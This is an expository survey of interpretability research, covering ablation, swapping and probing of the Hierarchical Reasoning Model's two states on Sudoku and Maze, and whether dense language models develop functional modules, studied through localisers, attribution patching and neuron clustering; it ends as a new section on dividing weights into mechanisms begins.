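HRM is a puzzle solver, not a language model. It has 27 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the K2 Team's dense 32B model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained it on hard Sudokus, 30-by-30 mazes, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of before-and-after grids. Each task had about 1,000 training examples, not counting altered copies. Because the model is small and a computer can check its answers, researchers have been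 able to test its two levels more thoroughly than the parts of most language models.

### A slow state and a fast state

HRM has two running states, each with a vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. A separate four-layer transformer updates each state:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, z_L is the low-level state and z_H is the high-level state. The model updates z_L twice, then z_H once, and runs this cycle twice to complete a *segment*. It runs up to 16 segments per puzzle, or up to 64 low-level updates and 32 high-level ones. After each segment, an output layer turns z_H into an answer for every cell.

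In this wiring, the low-level state receives the puzzle directly, while the high-level state gets information about it only through the low-level one. Only the high-level state is passed to the output. Wang and colleagues also describe the high-level module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and the low-level module for "rapid, detailed computations". They base this description on an analogy with brain areas that work at different speeds, but the equations don't require the modules to divide the work this way.

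Their own evidence for a division of labour is a measure of how many directions each state varies in, called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance along one of the state's main directions. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 4²/4 = 4. Variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 13²/103, or about 1.6, because most of the variance is along one direction. Over 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level one. In an untrained copy, the ratio was about 41 for both states, so the difference comes from training.

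Wang and colleagues point to a similar pattern in the mouse cortex, and they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It also fits a less interesting explanation, because a state that merely stored the current answer would vary in many directions across 100 different puzzles. The high-level ratio did rise as they added puzzles, while the low-level ratio stayed about the same.

### What happens without the hierarchy

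ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. It published the results in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. Repetition mattered much more, since going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points.

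Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers. This version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

These experiments show that a model trained without the hierarchy can still solve the puzzles. They don't show that the high-level module does nothing in the original HRM, because a retrained model can learn a different way to solve them. Researchers have to intervene on a trained model to find out what the module does in it.

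Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the two states but dropped the idea of a hierarchy, interpreting the high-level state as just the current answer and the low-level state as working memory. Decoding both states on a Sudoku supports this interpretation, since the high-level state corresponds to a solution and the low-level one doesn't. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) attributes this difference to training. The training error depends on predictions made from the high-level state, which pushes that state to encode the solution, while the low-level state can hold anything useful.

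Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network for both kinds of update. It solved 87.4% of the test Sudokus, compared with 82.4% for a version with separate networks and 55.0% for HRM. A single module in TRM therefore has two roles, and its input determines which one it performs. The input includes the puzzle when the network updates its working memory but not when it updates the answer.

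The second state did seem to help, because a TRM with only one state solved 71.9% of the Sudokus. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer a different explanation. They built a model with one state whose entries change at different speeds. The fastest entries copy the network's latest output, the slowest average its outputs over dozens of updates, and the model reads its answer only from the slower half. At its best checkpoint, this model solved 92.1% of the Sudokus, compared with 88.3% for the TRM they retrained. When they removed the averaging, the model solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones.

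Glass and colleagues conclude that the slow answer state helps mainly by preventing the model from memorising its training puzzles. This explains why the design trains well, while Jolicoeur-Martineau's account describes what the state holds when the trained model solves a puzzle. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and neither involves planning.

### Zeroing, freezing and swapping the states

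*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) is the most detailed study of the finished model. It first compares HRM with four other networks of about the same size on 500 Sudokus. A transformer that repeatedly updates a single state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM, and a similar design solved 48.4%. A transformer that makes only one pass solved at most 0.4%. The 51.4% came from the checkpoint that did best on those same test puzzles, and the other checkpoints solved between 25% and 34%, so the result doesn't show that the single-state model is better. But repetition is clearly essential, and the hierarchy has no obvious advantage.

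They then intervened on the released HRM models for Sudoku and Maze in several ways:

- **Zeroing** a state tests whether the model needs what the state contains.
- **Freezing** a state from some segment onward tests whether the model needs to keep updating it.
- **Transplanting** a state from another segment of the same puzzle tests whether later states contain a better solution.
- **Swapping** in the state from a different puzzle tests whether the answer follows the state's content.

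The table shows the percentage-point change in correct cells on Sudoku and in valid routes from start to goal on Maze. Segments are numbered from 0 to 15.

| Intervention | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Maze, high-level | Maze, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero at one segment (largest loss) | −26.0 | less than 1 | −38.5 | −4.5 |
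| Freeze from near the start | −9.1 | negligible | small | small |
| Swap at segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

On Sudoku, swapping gives the clearest result. Replacing the high-level state with one from another puzzle lowers accuracy from 78.3% of cells to 17.7% at segment 4, and to 11.6% at the last segment. The solution to an unrelated Sudoku would match about one cell in nine, or 11%, so the model is evidently answering the other puzzle. It even overwrites some of the printed clues, although it receives the correct clues again at every low-level update. The high-level state therefore contains a draft of the solution to one particular puzzle.

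The model improves this draft mostly in the early segments. Freezing the high-level state from segment 4 lowers accuracy by only 2 points, and by segment 8 the draft is almost finished. The transplants support this only weakly, since none of the reported ones changed accuracy by more than a point.

Zeroing either state at every segment lowers accuracy by the same 19.3 points and leaves about 62% of cells correct. The one-pass transformer also gets about 62%, so HRM seems to lose the benefit of repetition if it loses either state. Rodrigues and Kang put more weight on the single-segment results, where zeroing the low-level state has almost no effect. Both results make sense if the low-level state is a scratchpad. The model could refill it from the high-level state and the puzzle after one erasure, but couldn't make use of it if it were erased at every segment.

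### Why two interventions can disagree

On Maze, zeroing a state and swapping it for one from another maze lead to opposite conclusions about which state matters more. Zeroing the high-level state does much more damage than zeroing the low-level one. But swapping the low-level state lowers the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points from segment 4 onward, while swapping the high-level state has little effect until the last segment, where the share falls by 26 points.

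These interventions measure different things. Zeroing removes information that the model may be able to recompute. Swapping supplies false information that looks normal, so the model may have no way to detect the error. In the earlier restaurant example, the waiter can rewrite an order slip that the cook loses, but the wrong dish goes out if the cook gets the slip for a different table.

This would explain the low-level results on Maze. The model can rebuild an empty low-level state from the high-level state and the maze, but when the low-level state is wrong, the model uses it anyway. Swapping the high-level state may do little harm because the next update from the low-level state corrects it. Setting it to zero may do more harm because zeros are unlike any state that occurred in training, which is the usual concern about ablation. Researchers could check this by replacing the high-level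 state with its average over many mazes. If most of the damage disappeared, the unfamiliar values had caused it, rather than the loss of information about the route.

The measured effect of zeroing the high-level state also depends on the score. Zeroing it at every segment lowers the share of correct cells by only 0.8 points, but a single missing cell breaks a route, and most of the 900 cells are walls or floor that the model copies.

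Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the in-progress solution is in the high-level state on Sudoku and in the low-level state on Maze. They suggest that this is because the whole maze is visible from the start, so the model finds most of the route at once, while Sudoku takes longer. On Maze, the share of valid routes rises from 25% after the first segment to 89% after the second, then levels off at about 93%.

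The two models have the same architecture and the same names for their parts, but they learned to divide the work differently. A module's name or intended purpose is therefore a hypothesis about its function. Researchers can use it to decide what to test first, but it still has to pass the same tests of engagement, computation and later use as any other functional definition.

### Does the high-level state plan?

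"Planning" is vague, so researchers need a measurable version of it. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested one version, that the high level works globally and the low level locally. They added random noise to a state at a single cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within the adjacent cells along a maze path, the same 3-by-3 box in Sudoku, or the same object in ARC-AGI.

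In both HRM and TRM, on all three tasks, changes within the high-level state were at least as local as changes within the low-level state, contrary to what the names suggest. The difference was greatest for TRM on mazes, where 58% of the change in the high-level state stayed nearby, compared with 3% in the low-level state. In HRM on mazes, however, the high-level state carried effects further over repeated cycles.

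The result counts against a spatial reading of "global", but it doesn't rule out planning. Suppose the high-level state just marks each cell as on or off the route. Noise at one cell would change mainly that cell's mark, so the state would look local in this test, even though the marks together make up a complete route.

Another objection is that HRM might not reason step by step. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed individual Sudokus through the segments. Typically, the error stayed level for many segments and then dropped almost at once to zero, or the model got stuck on a wrong answer. HRM could also fail on a Sudoku with only one empty cell. Ren and Liu describe this as guessing. They did not analyze the division into two levels, because earlier work had found that it contributed little to performance.

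Rodrigues and Kang describe gradual refinement, which seems to contradict this, but their accuracy curves average over hundreds of puzzles. If ten puzzles each jump from wrong to right at a different segment, the average rises smoothly. Ren and Liu found smooth averages but sudden jumps on single puzzles. Freezing the states and recording the results for each puzzle would show whether the high-level draft improves bit by bit or all at once. A claim about what one level contributes depends on what the whole model is doing, which is still disputed.

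### Information that is readable but not used

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on both states. In the last segment, the probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. On mazes, the probes on the high-level state detected with 96% accuracy whether the model had drawn a valid route.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because one answer is much more common than the other. About 93% of the final mazes have a valid route, so a probe that always output "yes" would score about 93%. The probe for whether a Sudoku cell is correct scored 82.5%, and always answering "correct" would score about 82%. Other probes did much better than such guesses, including one that identified the digit in a cell with 99% accuracy.

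To check whether the model uses the information, they removed the direction each probe had found. If **w** is the probe's direction, with length 1, the operation is:

z ← z − (z · w) w

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). On Sudoku and Maze, this kind of removal had very little effect, about the same as removing a random direction.

The probes also failed to reveal the biggest functional difference between the two levels, which was how much each state mattered. On Sudoku, swapping the high-level state was disastrous and swapping the low-level one was nearly harmless, yet the probes' accuracies at detecting rule violations from the two states were within half a point of each other.

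The result shows that HRM doesn't depend on the particular direction a probe finds, but the model may still use information about rule violations. Each removal takes away one direction out of 512, and the same information may also lie along others. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the Sudoku probes from different starting points, they got noticeably different directions for the same property. To test whether HRM uses the information, researchers would have to keep removing directions until no probe could recover the property, and then see whether the model still solved the puzzle.

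The researchers didn't find a small set of important features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) either. They removed the 50 most active features from the SAE's description of the state, and separately removed 50 random ones.

| Task or model | Top 50 features removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −3.6 | −3.4 |
| Maze | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Sudoku, retrained with fuller gradients | −29.6 | −29.6 |

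With 16 features on Sudoku, removing the top ones did cost more, 3.1 points against 2.1. The advantage disappeared with larger sets.

Rodrigues and Kang interpret this as evidence that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state, but the damage may have a simpler explanation. To remove features, they replaced the state with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of it, then compared the result with the untouched model. Any reconstruction error therefore counts as damage from removing features, whichever ones they remove. This would explain why removing two different sets caused the same 29.6-point drop in the last row. It would also explain why removing random sets does so much damage on Sudoku, where nearly nine tenths of the dictionary's 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, removing most of their features would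 have changed almost nothing.

Comparing each ablation with a reconstruction that keeps every feature would separate the two effects. The results so far show that the most active SAE features have no stable advantage over random ones. HRM may still have a small set of important features, particularly since the most active features need not be the most influential.

### Hierarchies in language models

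Some researchers have since brought HRM's design into language models. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) builds the two-level recurrence into a small model that generates text. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) adds a recursive block to an existing language model whose own weights stay fixed, and names two of the block's vectors the "Answer State" and the "Latent Scratchpad".

These names are harder to check on language tasks. A Sudoku answer has one digit in each cell, so researchers can decode a state and compare it with the solution, but the answer to an open question can take many forms. Swapping would still work on questions with short answers. For example, in a two-step arithmetic problem, a researcher could swap in the scratchpad from a problem with a different intermediate result and see whether the final answer changes to match.

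A hierarchy can help a language model learn, but that doesn't show what each level does. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compared a two-speed model with one that repeats the same block uniformly, both with about 1.2 billion parameters. The two-speed model's prediction error was 4.18 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among 65 equally likely tokens, while the flat model's was about 7.6, equivalent to choosing among 2,000. The flat model did so badly that its training may have failed. An ordinary transformer slightly beat a two-speed model trained with the same settings, though its weights took up about twice as much memory. These comparisons measure only performance, so the slow level might plan sentences, or it might stabilise training, as Glass and colleagues propose for the puzzle solvers.

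Byte-to-chunk models such as H-Net and the Byte Latent Transformer have the other kind of hierarchy, with small networks for individual bytes and a larger one for chunks. The visible chunk boundaries show which bytes the large network receives as a unit. They don't establish how the networks divide the work, including whether the small ones handle spelling and the large one handles meaning, as one would guess.

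Patching could test that guess. A researcher could run such a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then insert the large network's output from the Italy run into the France run. If the large network determines the answer and the small one only spells it out, the model should write "Rome". If it still writes "Paris", the small network must get the answer, or enough information to work it out, by another path. A mixture such as "Pome" would suggest that both levels affect the choice of word.

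Concept-level models, which predict a representation of a whole sentence before producing its words, allow a similar experiment with sentences. Recurrent-depth language models run the same block of layers repeatedly and have no separate levels, so the question for them is whether different passes do different jobs. Freezing the state after a given pass, as Rodrigues and Kang did with HRM, would show which passes the answer still depends on. Swapping states between prompts would show when the answer becomes fixed.

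## Do functional modules arise in models not built to have them?

Mixture-of-experts models and hierarchical puzzle solvers are built with separate parts. Designers don't assign neurons in a dense language model to grammar or arithmetic, but training might still sort the neurons into functional modules, each supporting one kind of task.

To find a functional module in a language model, researchers need a list of kinds of task and a way to tell which neurons matter for each. Neuroscientists already have both for the human brain, and several teams have adapted them to study language models.

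### Language units found as in a brain scan

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a kind of experiment called a localiser. They show the person ordinary sentences and then strings of made-up words, and look for the regions that respond more to the sentences. People with damage confined to these regions have great difficulty with language but can often still do arithmetic, so the regions seem to be specific to language.

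In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave each of 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They used a t-test to compare each unit's activity on the two, and labelled the most selective 1% as language units. They then ablated these units in ten of the models. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without its language units it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating a random 1% of units left its continuation unchanged.

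Localisers for reasoning gave mixed results. One selected units that were more active on hard than on easy arithmetic, and ablating them did the expected kind of damage in only three of ten models. Another selected units that were more active on stories about people with false beliefs than on stories about outdated photographs, and ablating those did the expected kind of damage in only four of the ten.

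Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that even the language result reveals a language network. A few units have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and rounding their values can ruin a model. If the localiser selected such units, setting them to zero would badly damage the model for reasons unrelated to language. This objection applies more to the ablation than to the selection, because a t-test measures a difference relative to the unit's own variability, so large values alone don't produce a high score. Ablating random units with equally large activity would be a fairer control.

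The choice of units is also questionable, because each one is a single coordinate of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes.

AlKhamissi and colleagues point out a difference from the brain. A model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails at every task. Comparing sentences with gibberish seems to identify the units the model needs to process any text, and that set is too broad to separate language from reasoning.

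### Attribution patching

A narrower contrast uses *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of prompts with one small difference that changes the right answer. For example, the verb should be "are" after "The keys on the table" but "is" after "The key on the table". Researchers could test a neuron by patching its activity from the second prompt into a run on the first and measuring how far the model's preference for "are" falls. But Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, so testing each one would take about 2.3 million runs for a single pair of prompts.

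*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each part affects the output:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ,original − zᵢ,alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of neuron i on each prompt. L is the score of the original prompt's answer minus the score of the alternative prompt's answer. The last term is how much L changes per unit of change in the neuron's activity. Three invented neurons show how this works:

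| Neuron | Activity on "keys" | Activity on "key" | Change in L per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Patching neuron A should lower the model's preference for "are" by about (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.40 = 1.0. Neuron B distinguishes the prompts just as well but hardly affects the answer. Neuron C affects the answer but is equally active on both prompts, so it scores zero. This method would miss neuron C even if the model needed it to produce any verb at all.

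The formula is a linear approximation of a neuron's effect, so it can be wrong when that effect levels off. Researchers therefore use it to rank neurons and then test the highest-ranked ones with real interventions.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching on six open dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered four domains, each of which corresponds to a network in the human brain.

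| Domain | Tasks | Brain network | Example of a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language | The actresses (stand) / The actress (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Multiple demand, active in many difficult tasks | 86 + 15 / 86 + 16 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive physics | A rubber duck (floats) / an iron chain (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of mind | Ali won (joyful) / Ali lost (sad) |

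Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of code. For each task, the researchers used only pairs of prompts where the model answered both correctly. They added up each neuron's attributions at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

They compared the tasks' sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the measure used earlier for lists of experts. Two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and two tasks in different domains by 3.0%. If each set had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets would share only about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

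All six models showed this pattern. The researchers also ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps, without labels showing which task belonged to which domain. The resulting groups agreed well with the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the researchers had set the number of groups to four, so the result is better evidence for how they sorted tasks into domains than for the number of domains.

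The neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons were also common in the early layers. A researcher who ablated whole layers would therefore probably miss the division.

### What interventions on these neurons show

Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and changed their values while the model did another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. For example, in a run on "86 + 15", they set the chosen neurons to the values those neurons would have had on "86 + 16". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

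The 25.9-point average drop mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 380 of the 580 ordered same-domain pairs. The drop was 32.0 points for formal reasoning, 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain effects wasn't statistically significant.

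This intervention is a form of patching, and it can miss neurons that a task depends on. A neuron that marks plural nouns has nearly the same value on "86 + 15" as on "86 + 16", so exchanging the two values changes almost nothing, even if the model can't do the sum without that neuron. Replacing a neuron's activity with its average over many texts avoids this problem. The researchers tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on other tasks fell when they intervened on each domain's neurons.

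| Neurons from | Values swapped: same domain | Values swapped: other domains | Average values: same domain | Average values: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The neurons still matter more within their own domain when the researchers use average values, so the blind spot doesn't explain the main result. But the drops are much smaller. A loss of 8 points corresponds to a necessity of roughly 0.1 on the scale used earlier, and the figures for physical and social reasoning are even lower.

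Han and colleagues prefer swapping because average values can put a model into an unfamiliar state. They expected swapping to do more damage because it pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. Both points are reasonable, but an unfamiliar state should add to the damage, so it can't explain why average values do so little. The top neurons strongly influence the answer, but the model evidently answers most of the questions without useful information from them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

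As an example of longer text, the researchers also asked Qwen2.5-32B how several days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. With the language neurons set to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, its grammar was fine but its physics was wrong. This was a single question, and they had to set 5% of the neurons to zero, rather than 0.1%, to make the effect visible.

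This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units. The difference probably comes from the contrasts used to find the neurons. Both prompts in a minimal pair require the model to read English, so neurons that help equally with both, like neuron C, get no attribution. What Han and colleagues call language neurons are therefore the ones that determine particular points of grammar and word choice, which are only a small part of what the model uses to process language.

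### Do the neurons reflect reasoning or subject matter?

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. The overlaps might therefore reflect what the prompts are about, without any shared reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. It tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Its overlap within domains was 2.67 times its overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. The researchers argue that GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words, so the finer division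 must depend on being able to do the tasks.

The comparison shows that the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 small is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models and may represent those meanings less well. Comparing saved versions of one large model from before and after it learned a task would be a cleaner test.

The researchers also grouped the tasks by the wording of their prompts, using four measures of similarity. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, while the grouping based on neurons scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain still tended to overlap more after the researchers accounted for wording, though the effect was weakest with the measure designed to capture the meaning of whole sentences.

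Attribution patching gives some protection here too. A neuron that only responds to text being about people is equally active on both prompts in a pair, so its attribution is zero. A neuron that distinguishes good from bad is harder to rule out, because in six of the nine social tasks one answer is favourable and the other unfavourable, such as proud and ashamed, helping and coercing, or moral and immoral. That neuron could rank highly on most of the social tasks without contributing to reasoning about other minds.

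The wording controls compare prompts from different tasks, so they don't test this possibility. A better test would use pairs of prompts that don't mention people, such as one about a delicious soup and one about a disgusting soup. If the social neurons mattered just as much for these pairs, "distinguishes good from bad" would describe them better than "reasons about other people".

Han and colleagues suggest that modules arise because using separate neurons for different computations keeps them from interfering with each other. Predicting the end of a detective story, for example, can require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives all at once. The separation also makes training on one skill less likely to damage another. In the brain, using few neurons at a time saves energy, but nothing in a model's training rewards using fewer neurons. They conclude that modules can arise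 without pressure to save energy and may be a general feature of intelligent systems.

Superposition complicates this argument. Arithmetic and social reasoning are seldom needed for the same word, so they could share neurons with little interference. People also tend to write about mathematics and relationships in different places, so the division might come partly from how the training text is organised. Training one model on ordinary text and another on text that deliberately mixes the domains would help separate these explanations.

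### Grammar and the other uses of language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses "formal" linguistic competence to mean getting the form of language right, and treats it as the kind of processing that the language network carries out in people. "Functional" competence covers what people do with language, such as reasoning or recalling facts. To avoid confusion with formal reasoning and functional modules, tasks that involve formal competence are called form tasks here, and tasks that involve functional competence are called use tasks.

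Hanna and colleagues compared five form tasks with five use tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Form tasks included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and use tasks included naming the capital of France. For each task, they ranked the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers using a refined version of attribution patching. The task's circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

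They compared the circuits by counting the connections that two circuits share. They also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which is how much of its normal performance the model keeps on one task when only another task's circuit is left intact.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two form tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two use tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

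The faithfulness scores distinguish the two kinds of task, which the overlaps hardly do. Clustering the tasks by faithfulness separated all the form tasks from the use tasks, and did so more clearly when the researchers repeated the analysis with individual neurons. In the version published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that form tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them. These mechanisms can't do much alone, since one form task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another.

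Every circuit included every feed-forward layer. But the main analysis treated each of these layers as a single part, so different tasks may still use different neurons within a layer. The apparent amount of sharing depends heavily on the choice of part.

The two studies also select their parts differently. Hanna and colleagues include enough connections to preserve most of the model's performance, while Han and colleagues keep a fixed share of the most influential neurons. When Han and colleagues kept more neurons, the division between domains weakened:

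| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Han and colleagues reply that the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking, so a longer list adds less specific ones, and that larger sets overlap more by chance. Chance overlap explains only part of the change, since two random sets of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping values in the top 5% still reduced performance much more within domains (43.0 points) than across them (16.6 points).

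Both results would make sense if each task used a small number of specialised neurons and a much larger set that many tasks share. Researchers who keep only the most influential neurons would then see clear modules, while those who include everything needed to do the task would see much more sharing. Neither cutoff is wrong, but researchers who claim that a model is modular need to say which one they used.

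### Sorting neurons without choosing the tasks

The domains in these studies came from people. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm group the neurons and the texts at the same time. They recorded the activity of all the feed-forward neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 7,000 texts. The researchers choose the number of modules, K, and the algorithm assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one module. It tries to maximise this score:

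score = A × B, where B = K ÷ Σ 1/(nₖsₖ)

A is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, adjusted for each neuron's usual activity. Module k has nₖ neurons and sₖ texts. B is higher when the modules are similar in size.

Suppose four neurons and four texts are divided into two modules. If one module has three neurons and three texts and the other has one of each, B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8. If each module has two neurons and two texts, B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If A is 1.2 for the uneven division and 0.9 for the even one, their scores are 2.16 and 3.6. The even division scores higher although its neurons respond less strongly to the texts in their own modules.

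The algorithm starts from a rough grouping and moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same for each text. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves. Another language model then names each module based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

With ten modules, one was "Algorithmic Programming". With twenty, programming split into narrower modules, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". Writing also split, into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model.

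The number of groups requested could produce the same pattern. A method that has to make twenty groups instead of ten must make finer divisions, and the texts include many kinds of programming question that it could separate. We also can't use the score to determine how many modules the model has. If the modules are equal in size, B is proportional to 1/K², so going from 5 modules to 20 divides B by 16. In the 7B model, B fell by almost exactly that much, while A rose from 0.445 to 1.008. The total score therefore favours few modules, even though the activity within modules favours many.

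Yu and colleagues report that programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting they compared, which suggests that these broad groups are fairly stable. But the algorithm runs separately for each K, so the neurons in the debugging module may not come from the earlier programming module. Measuring how many do would directly test the hierarchy. Repeating the procedure from different starting groups would also show whether the same modules reappear.

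The study's main evidence is a classifier that predicts which of seven categories a text belongs to, such as coding or translation, from the average activity of each module. With 15 modules in the 7B model, the classifier was right on 82% of new texts, compared with 79% for modules from a standard clustering method and 14% for guessing. But the classifier is a probe, and the study reports no ablation, patching or other causal test, so the results don't show that the model uses the modules to write code or translate.

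Some of the names, such as "Short, Direct Queries", also describe kinds of prompt, so they indicate at most when a module is active. Researchers could test the supposed hierarchy causally by ablating the debugging module and checking whether the model got worse at finding bugs but could still write new programs.

Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to only one module, a simplification meant to find each neuron's main function. Their method therefore can't discover that two functions share neurons. Han and colleagues, by contrast, allowed their sets to overlap and measured how much they did.

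### Locating a function and explaining it

Even if the list of 2,000 neurons for two-digit addition were exactly right, we couldn't tell from it how the model adds. The model might carry ones, as people do. It might estimate the size of the answer in one place and work out the last digit in another. Or it might have memorised many of the sums. Each of these methods would produce a list of influential neurons spread over many layers.

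The interventions by Han and colleagues show that certain neurons affect some kinds of answer more than others. By the earlier tests, this is good evidence of specificity. The interventions don't show what makes each neuron active, what it computes or which later parts of the model use the result. The pattern of which tasks share neurons is very similar across the six models, but the models could still solve those tasks in different ways.

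It is also unclear which neurons would make up a module for a whole domain. If each task's set has 2,000 neurons, about 1,540 of them would be missing from the set for a typical other task in the same domain. A module made of the neurons common to every task might be tiny, while one that included every task's neurons would contain many that matter for only one task. The interventions show that the shared neurons are important, since changing one task's neurons often damages other tasks in its domain. But the researchers found partly overlapping sets with no clear boundary. They also measured overlap rather than connections, so their results don't show whether the neurons form a structural module.

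The link to the brain also depends on human judgement. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned those tasks to domains according to what each brain network is generally thought to do.

A list of neurons for each task may not be the best starting point for an explanation. If a model carried ones when adding, the neurons responsible might also help it work out prices, dates and times. They would then appear on several tasks' lists, mixed with neurons that do other things. To find them as a unit, researchers would have to divide the model by mechanism rather than by task.

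## Can a dense model's weights be divided into its real mechanisms?

To divide a model by mechanism, researchers have to find where each mechanism begins and ends. A model's built-in parts, such as its layers, rarely have the right boundaries, partly because one operation can run through several layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that predicts a closing angle bracket after `< u , v` with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant part of the second layer's attention output lowered this probability to 0.015, and doing the same in the third layer lowered it to 0.02. The model needs both layers for this prediction, so neither contains the whole operation.

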